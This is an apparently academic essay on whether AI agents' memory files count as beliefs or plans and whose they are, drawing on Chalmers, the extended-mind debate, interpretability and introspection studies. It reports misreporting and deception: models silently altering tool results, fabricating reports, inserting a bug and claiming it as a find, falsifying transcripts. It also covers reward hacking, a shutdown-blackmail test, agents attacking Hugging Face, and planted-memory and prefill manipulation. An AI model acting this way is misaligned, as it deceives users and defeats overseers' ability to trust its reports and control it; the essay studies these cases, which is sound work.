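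### Is the memory a log of the agent's thoughts?

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) wants researchers to explain AI systems in terms of their attitudes to propositions. He challenges them to achieve "thought logging", which means building a program that records these attitudes over time. An overseer would ideally have such a record. In his example, a chess program has the goal of winning, judges with a confidence of 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, takes that move as its goal, and makes it.

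A complete log is probably impossible, since the implicit beliefs alone could be endless. Chalmers suggests recording only active judgments, or only the most important attitudes.

An agent's memory isn't a thought log in his sense. His logging program would infer the system's attitudes from its computation, including its weights and activations, and from relevant facts about its surroundings. The model and the scaffold write the memory file as the agent works, and nobody checks it against the activations. The file might still contain much of what a log would.

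Smallville's files record goals and plans fairly well, but degrees of confidence badly. They also have something like what Chalmers calls reason logging, which links earlier attitudes to the later ones they helped produce. For example, the reflection that Klaus is dedicated to his research lists the numbers of four entries that support it. But the model itself generated that list as an account of its evidence, and it might have reached the same conclusion because Klaus is a student in a story.

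Chalmers considers whether chains of thought could serve as a log. They are already in sentences, so nobody has to decode them, but he objects that they are often unfaithful, leave out important attitudes, and are relevant only to systems that reason with them. The last objection does not apply to an agent's memory, because the agent uses it, but the other two do.

Unlike a log, a memory file can change what the agent does. A false entry in a log leaves the system's behaviour unchanged, but if someone writes in Isabella's file that she is planning a poetry reading, she may start planning one. The agent can make the file partly accurate by acting on it, which helps an overseer who wants to predict behaviour. But this works only for matters that someone has written down, and a log would be most useful for the others.

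### Reading the model directly

A thought log would need a way to read the model's internal states. When Chalmers surveyed the methods in early 2025, one of the most promising was the sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents a model's activity using a few features from a very large set. The largest trained on Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million features, of which about 100 were active at a time. Just under half seemed interpretable, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge.

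These features mostly correspond to concepts, and Chalmers points out that concepts aren't enough. If *kill* and *humans* are both active, the system might be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. An overseer who knew the whole proposition would still need to know whether the system believed it, wanted it or was only supposing it.

Gurnee and colleagues took a further step in July 2026 with a method called the Jacobian lens. A language model processes text in layers. For each token, it keeps a long list of numbers that every layer reads and adds to, and the list at the final layer determines what comes next. The lens measures which words a state in a middle layer tends to make the model say, either immediately or later. For each layer ℓ, the researchers calculated

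*J*ℓ = average of ∂*h*(final, *t*′) / ∂*h*(ℓ, *t*)

Here *h*(ℓ, *t*) is the list of numbers at layer ℓ and position *t* in the text, and *h*(final, *t*′) is the list at the last layer, at the same position or a later one. The derivative measures how a small change in the first list affects the second. Averaging over 1,000 prompts separates a general readiness to say a word from effects specific to one sentence. Multiplying a middle-layer list by *J*ℓ converts it to the form used at the final layer, and the model's usual last step then scores every word.

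In one test, the prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". "Spider" scored highly in the middle layers, though the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the internal pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 prompts of this kind, swaps produced the new answer 54% of the time with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% with Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

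Another test found something like an unwritten plan. The model was given the first line of a couplet, "The soldier marched into the night", and asked to write the second. Before it wrote a word, "fight" was already prominent in its processing. Replacing "fight" with "light" changed the ending from "the coming fight" to "the morning light", so the planned rhyme affected the words leading up to it. Friedman and Duede discuss work by Williams, who compared such planned words with Bratman's account of intention and found that they have some but not all of the features of intentions. A plan to hold a party has to last much longer than a line of verse, from one day to the next, and Isabella's does so in the file.

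### Words in the lens

A word can appear in the lens without affecting the answer. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and swapped the internal pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When the task was to name a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, the answer changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. When the task was to continue the passage, the model still wrote in Spanish. "Spanish" was prominent in the lens in both cases, so an overseer would have needed an experiment to learn whether the model was using it.

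Questions also change what appears in the lens. When the researchers had the model predict the next word of a story told in the past tense, it chose a suitable one, but "past" never appeared in the lens. The word did appear once they asked the model when the events took place. Asking an agent about its reasons may likewise lead the model to form a description that had no part in the original action.

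Even so, the researchers found considerations that the model left out of its output. During one audit, the newer Claude Opus 4.6 replaced a tool's wrong result with the correct value and didn't mention it. The words "hiding" and "secret" appeared in the lens around that moment. In another audit, Opus 4.5 received invented search results, ignored them and gave the user a made-up report. "Fake" and "injection" were prominent in the lens while it read the results, which suggests it had taken them for an attempt to manipulate it.

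The written reasoning revealed more in a test where Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant and learned that an executive who was about to shut it down was having an affair. The model wrote that the situation was a test in 71% of runs, and it attempted blackmail in none of 180. When researchers suppressed the internal patterns for "fake", "fictional" and similar words, the model described the situation as a test in only 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. In most of the other runs, it still refused on ethical grounds. So the model's belief that it was being tested affected its behavior. Reading the reasoning would usually have revealed that belief, but not how the model would behave without it.

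The closest thing to an unwritten aim came from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to exploit supposed biases in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal that it was doing so. "Reward" and "bias" appeared in the lens as the model began to reply, even when the question was only what 17 times 23 is. They never appeared for a comparison model without the training. However, the researchers using the lens knew which words to look for. An overseer who didn't know this would have had to pick them out from ordinary entries such as "assistant" and "chat".

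The lens still gives single words, so Chalmers's difficulty remains. "Fake" was prominent when Opus 4.5 took the search results to be false. It was also prominent when Opus 4.6 failed to find a real bug in some code and decided to insert one and present it as a discovery. The first case looks like a belief and the second like a plan, but we can tell them apart only from the surrounding text. Readable notes are much better for this because a sentence can state whether something is a belief or a plan.

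The patterns the lens detects account for less than 10% of the variation in the model's activity, and the model can perform routine tasks without using them, as it did when continuing the Spanish passage. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the same might be true of well-practised misconduct. Friedman and Duede add that results can depend heavily on the labels researchers choose. In studies of a network that plays the board game Othello, looking for black and white pieces gave very different results from looking for "mine" and "yours".

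One result supports relying on written statements. Researchers trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its conduct then improved in the same situations without interruption, although they hadn't trained that conduct directly. What a model would say if asked seems connected to its silent reasoning, even if it often leaves things unsaid.

### Inferring motives from 70,000 messages

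In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how three outside researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, tried to work out why. They had to rely mainly on text: more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent each other, and about 1,300 transcripts containing the agents' actions and unedited reasoning.

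Researchers traced messages to the agents that wrote and read them, and compared the messages with the agents' reasoning and the actions that followed. They concluded that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the automatic scorer for their tasks worked, and were less interested in stealing answers. For example, one agent had prepared an experiment that might have helped the others learn something about the scorer. In its reasoning, the agent estimated that the experiment had less than a 5% chance of helping and perhaps more than a 20% chance of harming its own result. It then deleted the experiment, minutes before submitting its work.

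A bare task list would leave out this kind of weighing, and here the action matched the reasoning. Other agents also read the messages and acted on them, much as an agent acts on its own notes. But nobody reran an agent with one sentence changed, so although the text and the action agree, the evidence doesn't establish that the stated motive caused the action.

The agents also had a reason to falsify the record, because they wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts. About 7% of the transcripts contained false statements about which commands an agent had run. All the cases the investigators found were small and easy to spot, but successful tampering might have left no trace. Outside readers see less than the investigators did, because OpenAI let the investigators publish only thirty extracts of the original reasoning, and they paraphrased others.

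The agents wrote in a compressed English with its own conventions, which made their notes easy to misread. They called an agent "poisoned" if it had seen its answer in a way it expected the scorer to reject. The investigators thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in a project until they learned on their third visit that it was an agent's name. People can't assume that a note's readers will take it at its plain meaning, especially when those readers are other agents that have been developing a shorthand together.

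There was also too much for people to read in the six days the investigators had at OpenAI. Many of the 1,300 transcripts were millions of tokens long. If they averaged two million tokens, or about 1.5 million words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 100 hours for one transcript and about 65 years of full-time work for all of them. The investigators gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which also powered about 5% of the agents in the incident.

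These assistants made mistakes that a careful person probably wouldn't have made, and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had described a harmful code change in innocent-sounding terms, and the assistant's summary didn't make clear that the description was deceptive. METR found no instance of an assistant lying, but its investigators weren't confident they would have noticed one.

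## Whose beliefs and plans would they be?

The investigators of the Hugging Face attack attributed motives to individual agents, even though dozens of those agents ran on the same model. If a sentence in an agent's memory is a belief, it has to be someone's belief, and it is similarly hard to say whose, because one party may write the sentence, a scaffold stores it, and a model that also serves thousands of other people reads it.

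### Otto's notebook

The best-known argument that written notes can be beliefs comes from *The extended mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998), which describes two people who want to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art. Inga thinks for a moment, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes down whatever he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the address in it and goes to 53rd Street too.

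Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she thought about it. Clark and Chalmers say the same of Otto, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her. They reject the alternative view that Otto believes only that the address is in his notebook, because it puts "one step too many" into every explanation of what he does. Nobody explains Inga's walk by her beliefs about her own memory. They also imagine a twin who is physically identical to Otto from the skin inwards but whose notebook gives the address as 51st Street. The twin walks to 51st Street, so the two men have different beliefs, and the difference is in their notebooks.

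Clark and Chalmers don't count every note as a belief. They list four features of Otto's case:

- **Constant use:** He rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it is relevant.
- **Easy access:** He can get at the information without difficulty.
- **Trust:** He automatically accepts what he reads there.
- **Past endorsement:** He consciously accepted the information at some earlier time, and it is in the notebook for that reason.

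Isabella's file meets the criterion of constant use very well. Her scaffold searches it before each decision, whereas Otto is sometimes without his notebook, such as when he showers.

Access is less certain. Clark and Chalmers imagine a woman called Lucy, whose brain has a poor connection to her memories. They say she still has her beliefs if she can reach the information, but they would hesitate to say so if she had to struggle for it with mixed results. Tom's scaffold failed to retrieve his record of the party when someone asked about it. Perrier and Bennett (2026), in *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents*, call a stored item "active" only when it can affect the model's next output. An inactive note could still be a belief, since Inga's memory of the address is inactive most of the time too. But a note that the scaffold kept failing to retrieve when it was needed would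 not meet the access condition.

Agents rely on their notes inconsistently. The agent that managed log files often relied on a note even after learning that the lock had switched, while models that had picked up false claims from a prompt often gave them up when challenged. Otto, by contrast, would presumably keep trusting the museum's address in his notebook even if someone asked him to reason from first principles.

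Past endorsement is the most problematic condition. Isabella's intention to hold a party came from the researchers, and her observations came from the game server. If endorsement is necessary, the party she spends an afternoon decorating for isn't her plan. Clark and Chalmers themselves doubt this condition, because a person might acquire beliefs through subliminal perception or memory tampering. It seems best to drop it for Isabella, since people don't consciously endorse everything they grow up believing either. Without it, however, anyone who can edit her file may be able to give her beliefs.

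### Connected to a mind or part of one

*The Extended Mind* (Menary 2010) collects responses to Clark and Chalmers. The philosophers Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa, two of their best-known critics, object that something can be closely coupled to a mind without being part of it. A violin responds to the violinist's movements, and the violinist adjusts to its sound, but nobody concludes that the violin is part of the violinist's mind. Similarly, Otto's notebook might constantly affect his thinking and still be only a tool he uses.

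This is a good reply to anyone who argues from coupling alone. The model writes notes that then influence it, but that influence doesn't make the file part of a mind. However, Clark and Chalmers also argue that the information in Otto's notebook has the role of a belief, and nobody would say that about a violin. So the question is still whether a note's role is similar enough to a belief's.

Critics also point out that the words in a notebook, like those in Isabella's file, get their meaning from the people who speak the language. Someone who thinks a belief can't get its meaning this way will deny that the file contains beliefs, however much the agent relies on it.

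Otto also has a mind without his notebook. If he lost the notebook, he would still want to see the exhibition, know what a museum is and believe that his notes had been reliable. Without Isabella's file, her model would keep its general knowledge and any belief-like states that go with it, but it would have no information about her cafe or guests. Her name, her job and her wish to hold a party were all in the file.

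If the model running Isabella has a mind of its own, her memory file might extend that mind as Otto's notebook extends his. The extended mind would then belong to the model, which is also running Klaus, Maria and everyone else in Smallville. If the model has no mind of its own, the file has nothing to extend, and any mind Isabella has must consist of the model, the file and the scaffold working together. Adams and Aizawa's objection has less force against this second view, because that view doesn't start with a mind and then add a notebook. But someone who holds it can't use the comparison with Otto to show that Isabella has a mind, because nobody doubts that Otto has one.

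The comparison is also weaker for plans than for beliefs. Otto's notebook records where the museum is, but his desire to go there is in his head. Clark and Chalmers do briefly suggest that a waiter who knows a regular customer's favourite meals might hold some of the customer's desires. Counting Isabella's plans as her own would mean taking that suggestion much further, because the intention that organises her whole week is a line in her file.

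### Four candidates and three cases

A stored sentence could belong to the model, the trained network that every user shares. It could also belong to a running instance, which is one copy of the model operating on particular hardware, or to a conversation thread, which is a series of exchanges joined by a running record. The last candidate is the whole agent, made up of the model, the scaffold, the memory and the means of acting.

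Three cases help separate them. In the first, an outsider adds a sentence to Isabella's file. In the second, engineers keep the file but replace the model that reads it. In the third, the same model reads both Isabella's file and Rajiv's.

| Candidate | An outsider plants a sentence | A new model reads the same file | One model serves two files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The model holds the belief, at most, while it reads the sentence | The beliefs pass to a new owner | One owner holds both characters' beliefs |
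| Running instance | The belief lasts, at most, as long as that machine is handling the file | The owner changes, as it does whenever the work moves to another machine | There may be one owner or two, depending on the hardware |
| Conversation thread | It is the thread's belief if it enters the thread and guides what follows | The owner probably stays the same if the thread continues | There are two owners |
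| Whole agent | It is the agent's belief if the agent relies on it | The answer depends on how much of the agent the model is | There are two owners that share a part |

The third case counts heavily against the model as the owner. Maria came to Isabella's party and Rajiv stayed away. If the model owned the plans in both files, it would have planned both to go to the party and to miss it. Saying that it planned to go *as Maria* and to miss it *as Rajiv* amounts to keeping two separate sets of plans, which is what the other views recommend. The model could still own whatever it carries into every file, such as a preference for a certain florist.

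A running instance of the model is no better a candidate for the owner of Isabella's beliefs. Requests for her next action could go to one machine in the morning and another in the afternoon, and a single machine might handle several characters in turn. Her beliefs would then change owner whenever her requests moved to another machine, even though the move made no difference to anything she did.

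A planted sentence is easier to accept as the agent's belief than as its plan. Suppose an outsider writes in Isabella's file that Klaus is allergic to nuts, and she changes the menu. It seems fair to say that she believes it, just as she would if someone had lied to her in person. Suppose the outsider also writes that she is planning to close the cafe for good. A person who found such an entry in her own diary might wonder who had written it, and it wouldn't be her plan until she adopted it. But Isabella's plan to hold the party was also written by an outsider, and the reason to call it hers is that she invited guests, found decorations and arranged help. On the whole-agent view, a planted plan could become hers in the same way. The outsider would still be to blame for what followed, because an agent can have a plan without being responsible for its origin.

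Replacing the model is the hardest case for the whole-agent view. If the model is like a cortex, replacing it seems to create a new person who has the old one's diary. If it is more like a processor that works on stored memories, Isabella could survive the change. The answer could depend on the new model, since some models that took over from a drifting agent continued its behaviour and others didn't.

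A new model may also process the notes differently because another model wrote them. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, had five models answer the same 20 prompts, then gave each model all of the answers to read. They measured how uncertain each one was about the next token, using the entropy

*H* = −Σ *p* ln *p*

where *p* is the probability that the model gives to each possible token. If two tokens are equally likely, *H* is 0.69. If one has a probability of 99% and the other 1%, *H* is about 0.06. Every model was less uncertain when it read its own answers than when it read any other model's. The difference was between 0.1 and 0.4 for models with around 70 billion weights and nearly absent for those with around 2 billion.

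So a model's own notes are in some sense more familiar to it. It may still rely on another model's notes, as an employee may use a predecessor's handover file. G. and Lindsey used models much less capable than today's best and didn't test agents, whose contexts mix their own writing with documents and tool results.

### Threads and memories

Chalmers asks what people are talking to when they talk to a language model. He thinks it is a virtual entity bound to a memory thread based on the conversation, rather than the abstract model or the hardware. On his view, the quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires belong to this entity.

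*Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* retells his comparison with an online shopping cart. An Amazon customer's cart runs on machines in several parts of the world, but it is still one cart, and the customer can add items to it and open it to see what is inside. An entity that answers questions could be real in the same way without being tied to one machine. Unlike a fictional character such as Frodo, it can respond to what a particular person has said.

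The comparison works well for the third case. Two customers have two carts, even if the same computers run both, because each cart has its own contents. It is less helpful with a change of model, since a cart doesn't do anything with its contents. If engineers replaced the shop's software overnight, the customer would expect the same items in the morning. But if the model changed during a long conversation, the user might notice at once that the replies were different.

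A reader of the pauldfr newsletter on Substack, addressed there as Simon, makes a proposal close to Chalmers's. He thinks people describe models as playing roles because they look for a single set of beliefs and desires for the whole model and can't find one. He would instead assign beliefs and desires to separate agents, roughly one per conversation. This explains how a model can argue for opposite views with different users without believing a contradiction.

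Counting agents by conversation doesn't work for Isabella, though, because she talks to many people and plans her day without talking to anyone. Her scaffold builds a new context for each decision, and the memory file connects them. A chatbot that remembers its user between sessions works the same way on a smaller scale. If each conversation were a separate agent, a sentence in that chatbot's memory would belong to dozens of agents. It seems simpler to count by memories, treating everything that relies on one continuing file as part of one agent. The word "roughly" in Simon's proposal allows this, and Chalmers's term "memory thread" may too.

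Congdon thinks the question of what physically embodies the interlocutor is interesting but unproductive. He may be right about an ordinary chat, but the question matters to an overseer who discovers a dangerous plan and has to decide what to remove. Deleting the file may be enough if the plan depends on it, but a plan that comes from the model's weights could turn up again in every other agent that uses the model.

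### Are there stable agents to own anything?

Counting agents by their memories works only if a memory keeps an agent the same over time. In their 2025 position paper, Perrier and Bennett deny that it does. They think anything we call an agent has to meet four conditions. We must be able to tell it apart from its surroundings (identifiability). It must remain the same agent while it runs (continuity) and when it is restarted (persistence). Its descriptions and actions mustn't contradict one another (consistency).

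They argue that a memory store doesn't guarantee any of these. The model's next output can still depart from what the store contains. If two agents used the same model and their memories partly overlapped, it would be unclear whether they were two agents or two views of one system. One agent might also switch between memory stores as it worked. By contrast, a person has one body, and laws determine what belongs to a company.

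The company example also seems to help the other side. A company has no single body, its staff change and its departments sometimes contradict each other, but people can still tell which debts are its own from public records and legal practice. Developers could give an agent a similar identity by recording which file it uses, who may write to that file and what happens when someone copies it. Overlapping memories would still produce unclear cases. Clark and Chalmers accept unclear cases for people too, and suggest that in an unusually interdependent couple, one partner's mind might hold some of the other's beliefs.

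Perrier and Bennett are on stronger ground when they ask whether an agent's stored commitments ever work together. Their 2026 paper divides an agent's history into windows of several steps and gives it two scores for a set of items such as its role, its goal and its limits:

- *P*(weak) is the share of windows in which every item is active at some step.
- *P*(strong) is the share of windows in which all the items are active at the same step.

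The strong score can never be higher than the weak one. Suppose Isabella's file records that she runs a cafe, that she is planning a party and that she has promised to spend no more than $50. Over ten windows, retrieval brings up each sentence at least once per window, but all three are in the context together in only four. Her weak score is 1 and her strong score is 0.4. She would correctly answer questions about her job, her party or her budget, but she could still spend $80 on decorations if she chose them at a step when the promise wasn't in the context.

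Several beliefs belong to one person partly because they can influence a decision together. An agent whose strong score is low would have little of that unity, although people have lapses too, such as forgetting their budgets while shopping.

### Words put in a model's mouth

People sometimes protest that they never said what someone has attributed to them. If a model could reliably do the same, the agent would have some protection against planted notes, and its sense of authorship might help settle which beliefs and plans are its own. Some systems let a user write part of the model's reply, which developers call prefilling. Lindsey (2026) used prefilling in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* to test how models tell their own words from other people's.

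He showed Claude models a sentence and asked what word came to mind, but he filled in the answer himself with a random word, such as "bread". On the next turn, he asked whether they had meant to say that or it was an accident. The models usually said it was an accident.

A model might reach that answer just by seeing that "bread" had nothing to do with the sentence. To test whether the model also checked its earlier processing, Lindsey recorded its internal activity when it was about to discuss bread, subtracted the average activity for other words, and added the resulting pattern while the model was reading the sentence. The text was unchanged, but Claude Opus 4.1 now often accepted the word as intentional. It also made up a reason for having thought of bread, and in one case backed away from its own reason as too odd.

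Lindsey repeated the test with 50 pairs of sentences and words. Neither adding the pattern for a different random word nor adding the right pattern after the reply had the same effect. The effect was strongest in a layer slightly over halfway through the model. Opus 4 and 4.1 showed it most, though many of the other models showed it to some degree. This is good evidence that the models used something like a record of what they had been about to output.

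G. and Lindsey found a similar check in a different model, Llama 3.1 70B. When given a request such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", the model tended to settle on a topic before it wrote anything. By replacing its stored processing of the question with processing from a request about another topic, the researchers could make the model report that someone had inserted an answer it had chosen freely. They could also make it accept an inserted answer as its own. The replacement worked even when they made it just before the model gave its verdict, so the model seems to compare its answer with its earlier intention only when someone asks.

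These results establish less about an agent's notes. Lindsey stresses that such abilities are highly unreliable, that his method puts models in an unnatural situation, and that the mechanism may be shallow. In another of his experiments, Opus 4.1 noticed and named a pattern added to its activity only about 20% of the time. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic (2026)* broadly reproduced that experiment with Qwen and Llama models, which often noticed that something had been added but named the wrong concept. A note from last week is also harder to check than a reply from the previous turn, because the file preserves the words but not the activity that produced them. The model would have to judge whether the note was its own from the content and style, or from whatever the scaffold recorded about its source.

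Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested newer models on questions about harmless preferences, such as whether they would choose independent or blockbuster games. They used only questions that a model answered the same way across seven rewordings, then inserted text that favoured the other answer. When asked, Claude Opus 4.5 recognised the insertion in 9% to 35% of cases, depending on its position, and never identified its own text as inserted. The recognition rate rose considerably when the researchers gave the model more help.

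The model's reports often didn't match its behaviour. When the inserted text was a whole earlier reply, Opus 4.5 returned to its usual preference in 28% of cases while still claiming the reply as its own. When the text was the beginning of its current answer, in 28% of cases it recognised the insertion but went along with it anyway. An agent might similarly ignore a planted note without mentioning it, or say that the note wasn't its own and still follow it.

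Asking a model about tampering can also influence its answer. *Sleight of Word Benchmark (2026)* describes a bias towards yes when models are asked whether they detected a change, so it tests for unprompted reactions. These seem to be rare. When Wang and colleagues had models continue altered conversations, the models almost never mentioned the replaced replies, and only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ever did.

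In longer records of programming work, models relied partly on superficial signs, including formatting, to judge whether the work was their own. Opus 4.6 disowned nearly everything, including most of the successful work it had done itself. Gemini and GPT-5.2 were more likely to claim work as their own if it had succeeded.
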